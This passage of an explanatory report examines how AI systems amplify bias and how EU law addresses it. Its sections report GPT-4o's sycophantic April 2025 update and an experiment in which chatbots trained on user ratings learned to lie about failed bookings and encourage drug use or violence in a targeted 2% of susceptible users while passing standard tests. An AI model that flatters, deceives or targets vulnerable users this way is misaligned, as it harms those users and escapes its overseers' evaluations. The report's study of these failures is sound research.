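Chatbots repeat part of the pattern. Some companies train them on their users' ratings, and OpenAI discovered a harm linked to this only after it released an update to everyone. Models also work less well for some groups than for others. But no published study appears to have followed a chatbot over time to see whether its use widens those gaps.

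### Shared features

Chatbots resemble social media closely enough that Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, urges regulators to learn from the failure to regulate social media in time. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017. The table compares the two, using ChatGPT in spring 2025 as the example chatbot.

| Feature | Engagement-ranked feed | Chatbot |
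|---|---|---|
| Users' responses | Predicted clicks, replies and shares set the order of posts | Ratings are one of several training signals |
| Updates | Continual retraining | Five major updates to one model in about a year |
| Personalisation | A different selection of posts for each user | One shared model, which can draw on a memory of each user |
| Scale | 2.2 billion Facebook users in 2018 | 500 million ChatGPT users a week |
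| Network effects | Users supply the posts and respond to one another | Conversations are mostly private |
| Outside access to data | Mostly up to the company | Mostly up to the company, though outsiders can question the model |

Belli recalls that social media companies began to share internal data with outside researchers around the time the Twitter team started. US law did not require them to, so they could withdraw the data whenever they liked.

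### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest parallel so far is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

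The weight of each signal matters, as it did in Facebook's ranking formula. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality score plus a weight times its chance of a thumbs-up. An honest opinion of someone's business plan scores 8 for quality and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 6 and has a 90% chance. With a weight of 5, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 11 to 10.5, but with a weight of 10, the flattering one does, 15 to 14.

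Before launch, the model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured it. A trial that counts thumbs-up ratings was unlikely to catch sycophancy, because training had rewarded the model for earning those ratings.

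The update began to reach users on 24 April and reached all of them the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a launch even when other measures look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These are OpenAI's own explanations, and it did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

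The harm came to light after launch, but the fault was already in the update, and a suitable test could have found it. In this way, it resembles Facebook's failure to check its Burmese translations more than the slow change in how political parties wrote. The episode is not in itself a case of unfairness between groups, and OpenAI reported no comparison of how the update treated different kinds of users.

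### When only some users reward bad advice

Training a model on ratings can lead it to treat one group of users differently from the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, and simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked with another language model, which played the users and rated the replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

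At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit, and the chatbot learned to exploit them within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error. It agreed with extreme political opinions. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence to do so.

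The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible, with backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to tell the two groups apart even when the susceptible users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible. Before training, the model had behaved well with both groups in these conversations, so training created the difference.

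Such a change would hardly show in an average, or would look like an improvement. Suppose 70% of ordinary users give a thumbs-up both before and after training, while the figure for the susceptible 2% rises from 50% to 90% because the chatbot now tells them what they want to hear. The overall figure rises from 69.6% to 70.4%. Two percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been 10 million people.

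Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

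The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. No real people took part, and the researchers chose both the 2% figure and how those users gave ratings. Real vulnerable people may rate answers less consistently, which would make them harder to target. However, the harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

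### A preference for model-written text

A different kind of disadvantage arises when models choose between text written by people and text written by models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to recommend one of two products or scientific papers. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever came first. The table shows how often each judge chose the version by GPT-4. The human figures leave out people who had no preference.

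| Judge | Product descriptions | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% |
| People | 30% | 65% |

For products, the models' preference was the opposite of people's. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's version, so it may have been better written, and Laurito and colleagues regard that result as inconclusive. The human judges were research assistants rather than shoppers. The study compared the models' choices with people's, not with the models' training data, so it cannot show where the models' preference came from.

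Who loses depends on whether models favour all model-written text or mainly their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the later, published version of the experiment, in which five models judged one another's writing. Models picked their own text over the human version only 1.9 percentage points more often than they picked another model's, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. People who write without a model would therefore lose to people who use any capable model.

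Xu, Li and Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models preferred CVs they had written themselves to those written by people or by other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who submitted human-written CVs. Because the comparison is with human writing, a general preference for AI-written text, shared across models, could also explain that advantage. But if models do favour their own style in hiring, applicants would gain by guessing which one the employer uses.

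Laurito and colleagues warn that the price of a good model could become a tax on taking part in the market. It could also create a gap between social groups if some groups use the models more than others. Suppose equally qualified applicants make the shortlist 30% of the time with a model's help and 20% without it. If 60% of one group and 40% of another use a model, their shortlisting rates are 26% and 24%, even though the screening software has no information about the groups.

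The models already had these preferences when they were released. The preferences could grow if employers train later screening tools on records of successful applications, which would contain more and more model-written text. Neither hiring nor shopping studies have tested this.

### Unequal service by accent and dialect

Some gaps in service depend on how a person speaks or writes. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, an interview with Smith (2026), Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah describe testing ten models whose parameters are public. They gave the models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly each model associated the speaker, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible".

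Abdullah calls the bias covert because the researchers never mentioned race to the models. The bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary tests of its answers will miss it. How much it matters would depend on the product. Software that ranks tenants by these probabilities would apply the bias directly, whereas a chatbot's reply to a tenant might not reveal it. Orji recommends that organisations test a model on their users' dialects before deployment instead of waiting for a complaint.

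Models that process speech can also respond differently depending on the speaker's accent. *VIBE* (2026) found the largest differences between accents when people asked for advice, with an average score of 8.25 on its measure of disparity, and the smallest when models reviewed job candidates, with a score of 1.97. These figures come from recordings of only 24 speakers, but the models most affected by accent in one collection of recordings were generally the most affected in another.

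Such differences can be hard to see when the answers are equally polite. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model compared the answers given to speakers with different accents. It judged them equally respectful 88% of the time, yet answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of their overall comparisons, the lowest share of any accent. The gap in helpfulness varied widely between models. A second ranking method found no significant difference between accents, so the disadvantage may be small.

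*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that nine models were relatively robust to demographic factors such as the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language and the order of the possible answers.

Small differences can have serious consequences in hiring. Allison Koenecke, who studies speech recognition, told Axios (*AI can't hear everyone equally*, 2025) that many of the largest US companies use HireVue, a tool that transcribes and scores recorded interviews. HireVue replied that its assessments help ensure fair evaluation. Koenecke said that a biased speech model leads to different outcomes for different people, even though using the same model for everyone may look fair.

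All these tests used prepared sentences or recordings on finished models, so the gaps they found did not need public use to appear. Each test measured the gaps only once, so it can't show whether they later grew or shrank. They could grow if badly served speakers stopped using the models and so produced less data, as in the earlier simulations of autocomplete.

### Where the comparison breaks down

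Politicians and publishers learned to write angrier posts because the social media feed gave those posts a larger audience. Chatbots have no equivalent of this, since a chatbot usually answers one person in private. A similar pattern could develop where models choose between texts, because sellers and job applicants would then have a reason to write in the style that models select more often.

Chatbot training also has more ways to counteract a drift towards whatever users reward. OpenAI says post-training starts from a pre-trained model and uses example answers and several reward signals. In laboratory experiments with continual preference training, some traits accumulated in the parameters from one update to the next. A bias can't accumulate this way if every update starts again from the pre-trained model, but it could still accumulate through the ratings, because they come from people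 who have been talking to the previous version.

A company can withdraw a faulty model in a day, but that doesn't undo the actions people have already taken on its bad advice. People may also carry a model's bias into their own decisions, as participants did in the hiring experiment at the University of Washington.

Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a feed, because they can ask the same question in several dialects and compare the answers. A chatbot's memory makes this test less reliable, since a new test account may not get the same answers as someone who has confided in the chatbot for a year. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found would be even harder to detect from outside. They argue that only the developer can check for it properly, using the kinds of conversation the model was trained on.

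### What company data could show

To find out whether bias grows with use, a company would need to give every version of its chatbot the same tests and publish the results by group. Even a steady increase would not prove that use was responsible, because the model and its other training data would also have changed. The company could determine whether use was the cause by training two versions from the same starting point, one with data from users and one without.

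Suppose the first version of a voice assistant misunderstands speakers with one accent 6 percentage points more often than speakers with another, and the gap grows to 9 points by the fourth version. If the company retrains the fourth version without user data and the gap is still 9 points, the user data did not cause the increase. If the gap falls to 6 points, the user data probably did. The company could also study people's behaviour with a long-term comparison like Twitter's, in which some users kept the chronological feed. It would keep some users on an unchanged model while updating the rest, then compare how each group's questions, ratings and rate of leaving changed.

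Companies also need to break down the ratings by group. If a minority makes up 20% of users but rates 2% of the answers it receives, while the majority rates 5%, the minority supplies only 9% of the ratings. Companies often don't know a user's dialect or ethnicity, so they would have to ask volunteers for this information, and they would need enough volunteers in each group to detect a change of a few points.

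## What limits amplification before and after launch?

The remedy depends on the cause of the amplification. If a model exaggerates a bias because it always outputs the likelier label, its developer can change the cutoff without retraining. Doing so almost eliminated the measured amplification in one of the earlier image tests. If rare examples have too little influence on training, the developer has to change the training objective. If a system learns only from the results of its own decisions, someone has to collect evidence that those decisions would not produce. European law now addresses feedback loops directly, but the main duty does not apply until December 2027.

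### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. Reweighting can give every group the same total weight. Group-robust optimisation instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

objective = smallest possible value of [ largest average loss in any group ]

Suppose a firm has files on 900 men and 100 women and could end up with any of three models. Bold marks the best value in each of the last three columns.

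| Model | Loss, men | Loss, women | Average over all files | Average with groups weighted equally | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.14** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | **0.25** | 0.30 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | **0.28** |

Model A scores best under ordinary training, B under reweighting and C under the group-robust objective. Model C is slightly better than B for women, but the harm per man is four times the benefit per woman. The group-robust objective doesn't count such harm until the group bearing it becomes the worst off.

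Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on predicting hair colour in celebrity photographs and on pictures of birds. They defined each group by an attribute and a class, such as gender and hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 celebrity training photographs showed blond men, so a model could use gender as a clue to hair colour. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird training pictures showed waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy on new pictures.

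| Training method | Hair: average | Hair: worst group | Birds: average | Birds: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 94.8% | 41.1% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group-robust, full length | 94.7% | 41.1% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Group-robust, strong penalty on large parameters | 93.5% | 86.7% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

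The group-robust objective made no difference to the hair model when training ran to full length. A large network eventually fits almost every training example, so hardly any loss remains in any group for the objective to reduce. The benefit of reweighting fades for the same reason. Stopping training early or penalising large parameters prevents this perfect fit, but helped the rare groups only when combined with the group-robust objective. The successful combinations lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points compared with ordinary full-length training.

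Models also tend to lose more accuracy on small groups when they move from training examples to new ones. In one model that classified birds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a number the developer chooses. A group of 100 has ten times as much added to its loss as a group of 10,000, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

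Researchers still use the method for comparison. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists the method's accuracy on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, as 74.5% for the worst group and 78.9% on average.

### Does protecting the worst group stop amplification?

High accuracy in every combination of group and class puts a ceiling on amplification. If e is the highest error rate in any combination, a little algebra gives:

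amplification ≤ e × (1 − gap in the data)

At the firm whose recruiters hired 30% of men and 20% of women, if e is 12%, roughly what the best hair model achieved, the tool can add at most 10.8 points to the ten-point gap, enough to double it. If e is 59%, as in the full-length hair models, the limit is 53 points, which is too high to offer any protection.

Similar accuracy for each group is even weaker evidence that a model isn't amplifying bias. *BRIDGE the Gap* breaks amplification down into false high scores, which raise a group's rate of high scores, and false low scores, which lower it. Suppose a model wrongly gives high scores to 8% of native speakers and 3% of English learners, and wrongly gives low scores to 5% of native speakers and 9% of English learners. The total error rates are similar, at 13% and 12%, but the model raises native speakers' rate of high scores by 3 points and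 lowers English learners' rate by 6, widening the gap by 9 points.

Developers therefore need to measure amplification as well as accuracy when they choose between models. They could discard every checkpoint whose accuracy is more than, say, one percentage point below the best, then pick the remaining one with the least amplification. This adds little computation to training and would catch a bias that grows late in a run. It can't help if all the candidates share the bias, and the test has to use the same cutoff or temperature as the finished product.

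### The need for group labels

Group-robust training requires a group label for every training example, although the finished model doesn't need one for new cases. *ProME* (2026) points out that these labels are costly or infeasible to collect for large datasets, and proposes a method that trains without them. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its label-free method is competitive with an established one that uses group labels, and beats it on a language task.

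Methods that train without group labels may still need them to select the final model. In the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method relied on group information for this step. A few labels may not be enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) attributes erratic results to having only two examples from each minority group in the data used to choose between models, so that a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study also tested software-generated labels, and one method's results sometimes differed by more than 10 points from those with true labels.

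Labels also determine whom the training protects. A group called "waterbirds on land" contains many species, and a model can do well on the common ones and badly on the others. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix within minority groups, most existing methods lost accuracy on the bird pictures. On the celebrity photographs, the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 34.7%. Accuracy could also fall for a group labelled "women" if the applicants' ages or ethnic backgrounds changed.

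The worst-off group may differ from one model to the next. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) measured how often a model's set of possible answers included the right one. When each group had its own threshold, the group that most often had the lowest rate did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups were equally likely to come last. A developer who chooses one group to protect in advance and reports only on that group could easily miss the one that ends up worst off.

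### Breaking the chain between models

Fresh human data limits how far bias can grow when models learn from earlier models' outputs, particularly if the developer also avoids sharpening. Testing every model on the same human examples can reveal a gradual decline, although an old test set will miss declines that affect only groups it doesn't include.

To keep human data separate, developers have to know which data is synthetic. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on the content their systems generate. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (Marcelin, 2025, updated October 2026), for certain generators already on the market before August, this duty applies from 2 December 2026.

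The benefit depends on how many marks survive. Suppose half of the text a developer collects is synthetic. If a filter removes 80% of the synthetic text, people will have written 83% of what remains. If copying and paraphrasing have stripped most of the marks and the filter removes only 20%, the figure is 56%. Marks also can't identify text that people wrote under a model's influence.

Restarting each round from an earlier model stops a bias from accumulating in the parameters, but it does not remove the bias from the data. In the biography experiment, the gap between men and women widened even with restarts. Restarting therefore works better alongside fresh human text than as a substitute for it.

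### Safeguards for systems in use

Each of the main safeguards after launch has its own blind spot.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised exploration | Good applicants, items or places that the system passes over | Bias in how people judge or record the results |
| Long-running control group | Changes that build up among people exposed to the system | Effects that reach the control group too |
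| Results split by group | Harm to a small group that an average hides | Groups without labels, and people who have left or never used the system |
| Staged release | Faults that appear within days or weeks | Slow changes in what people post, sell or write |
| Outside audit | Problems the company did not look for or did not report | Effects visible only in internal data |

Exploration gives a system evidence about the cases it would normally reject. Suppose a screening tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from a minority, and the firm interviews a random 5%. It will meet about ten minority applicants, and each must count as 20 rejected ones when the firm retrains the tool. If three of the ten are suitable, the best estimate is that the tool wrongly rejected 60 of the 200, with a standard error of about 29. Interviewing 20% of the rejected minority applicants would halve that error,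 but the firm would then have to count each of them as five people rather than 20 to avoid overcounting them in the training data.

Control groups have to be large enough to measure error rates among minority users. If a minority makes up 2% of users, a control group of 50,000 contains about 1,000 of its members. If the system makes errors for 20% of them, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points. A company could therefore detect a 4-point rise in the error rate among minority users outside the control group, but could easily miss a 1-point rise.

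A larger experiment doesn't remove effects that reach both groups, such as angrier posts by politicians that also appear in the control group's feeds. A company could instead change the ranking in some countries or languages and not in others, so that writers and readers in each are subject to the same formula. But it would then compare a few dozen places, which differ in many other ways, instead of millions of people.

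A staged release helps only if the company measures the right things and decides beforehand which results would stop the launch. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update on a small number of users, whose favourable reactions made the problem harder to see. The early stages also need to include smaller languages, because a trial in English alone would not have revealed Facebook's faulty translations from Burmese.

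Outsiders can test some systems without permission, as the researchers who bought ads on Facebook did. But to learn whether a system's use increased its bias, they would need old versions of the model and records of its training data, which usually only the company has.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the AI Act is the provision closest to bias amplification, and it covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect what the system later takes in, or reduce it "as far as possible", according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*. They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops. The article sets no numerical limit and specifies no method for measuring the bias.

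"High-risk" is a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit, education and policing, and the Act's list specifically mentions targeted job ads. It generally leaves out social media feeds and general-purpose chatbots. The phrase "continue to learn" may also cause disputes, because a company that retrains its model privately and releases a new version every few months could argue that no single version learns after launch.

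*Article 10* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) partly closes that gap. It requires developers to examine the data behind high-risk systems for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. These duties apply whether or not the system keeps learning after launch.

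In a student paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act still leaves a gap for bias that emerges only in use. Deman describes the Act as a product-safety law that regulates bias as a technical fault and leaves the question of whether a result is discriminatory to existing equality law. A developer could therefore meet the technical duties and still lose a discrimination case.

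The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime under a written plan. It doesn't explicitly require providers to split the results by group. It also exempts sensitive operational data from police forces that use the systems, which could include the patrol records needed to detect a runaway feedback loop in predictive policing.

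The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed much of this. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates for Articles 10 and 15:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 72 is not among the postponed provisions, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because it is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

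One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Systems already on the market when the duties begin may remain exempt for longer, because the transitional rules generally apply the duties to them only if their design later changes significantly.

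### What the Digital Services Act requires

Feeds and ad delivery fall mainly under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and how their recommender and advertising systems influence the risks. A change like Facebook's 2018 ranking formula would probably now need such an assessment before launch.

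Article 35 requires a company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, which can include changing its algorithms. Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They could use the data to compare what different groups see in ranked and chronological feeds. A study of hate speech in Myanmar would probably not qualify by itself, because the research must concern risks in the EU.

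EU regulators have begun to take action over ranking itself. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. EU officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). On 3 December, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to deal adequately with scam ads. TikTok and Meta can contest the findings, and each could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. None of these cases concerns unequal treatment of groups.

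In the United States, the relevant duties come mostly from state employment law. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Neither state sets a limit on amplification, but four years of records could show whether a gap between groups had grown.

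### Do legal duties change anything?

Critics of audits and risk reports worry that companies will describe a problem every year without fixing it. The case against Meta partly supports this worry. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Meta identified the risk of scam ads in its first four annual risk assessments, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged across them. TikTok had also named some of the problems in its assessments before the Commission raised them. But the reports make it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know about a problem. A regulator can now demand a company's assessment, whereas Facebook's internal research became public mainly because an employee disclosed it.

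Some duties have forced changes. Meta committed to making it simpler to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, and on 30 November 2026 the European Commission made those commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). These changes don't affect how Meta ranks content.

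The best evidence on bias comes from Meta's variance reduction system, which had far more effect on housing ads, where the US settlement required it, than on job and credit ads, where Meta introduced it voluntarily. The difference suggests that a numerical target with outside review achieves more than a general promise, although the system's settings may have differed for other reasons.

Privacy is a more difficult objection, because splitting results by ethnicity or religion requires data on people's ethnicity or religion. The AI Act addresses this with an exception to EU data protection rules. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to a new article and extended it to other AI systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows companies to use this sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or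 anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The extension does not oblige anyone to test systems that are not high-risk. Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal for a looser test of necessity, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

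These safeguards make misuse less likely, but they complicate long-term monitoring. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned. The article also forbids giving other parties access, which could make an outside audit harder. Asking volunteers for the information would reduce the privacy problem, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't.

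Correcting one measure of bias can also make another worse. Suppose 50% of men and 30% of women who apply for a job are qualified, and a tool accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group. Overall, it accepts 45% of men and 31% of women. To raise the rate for women to 45%, the firm might accept 95% of the qualified women and about 24% of the unqualified ones. That closes the overall gap, but a qualified woman now has a better chance than a qualified man.

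No technical fix can satisfy both standards here without changing how the tool treats qualified and unqualified people. Which standard matters more depends partly on whether the firm can trust its record of who is qualified. If the ratings are sound, equal chances for qualified applicants are easier to defend. But if prejudice lowered the women's ratings, giving equal chances to applicants rated "qualified" does not treat women equally, and the case for closing the overall gap is stronger. A firm will find it harder to pick whichever result looks best if it chooses its standard before testing, explains the choice and publishes the other measures too.
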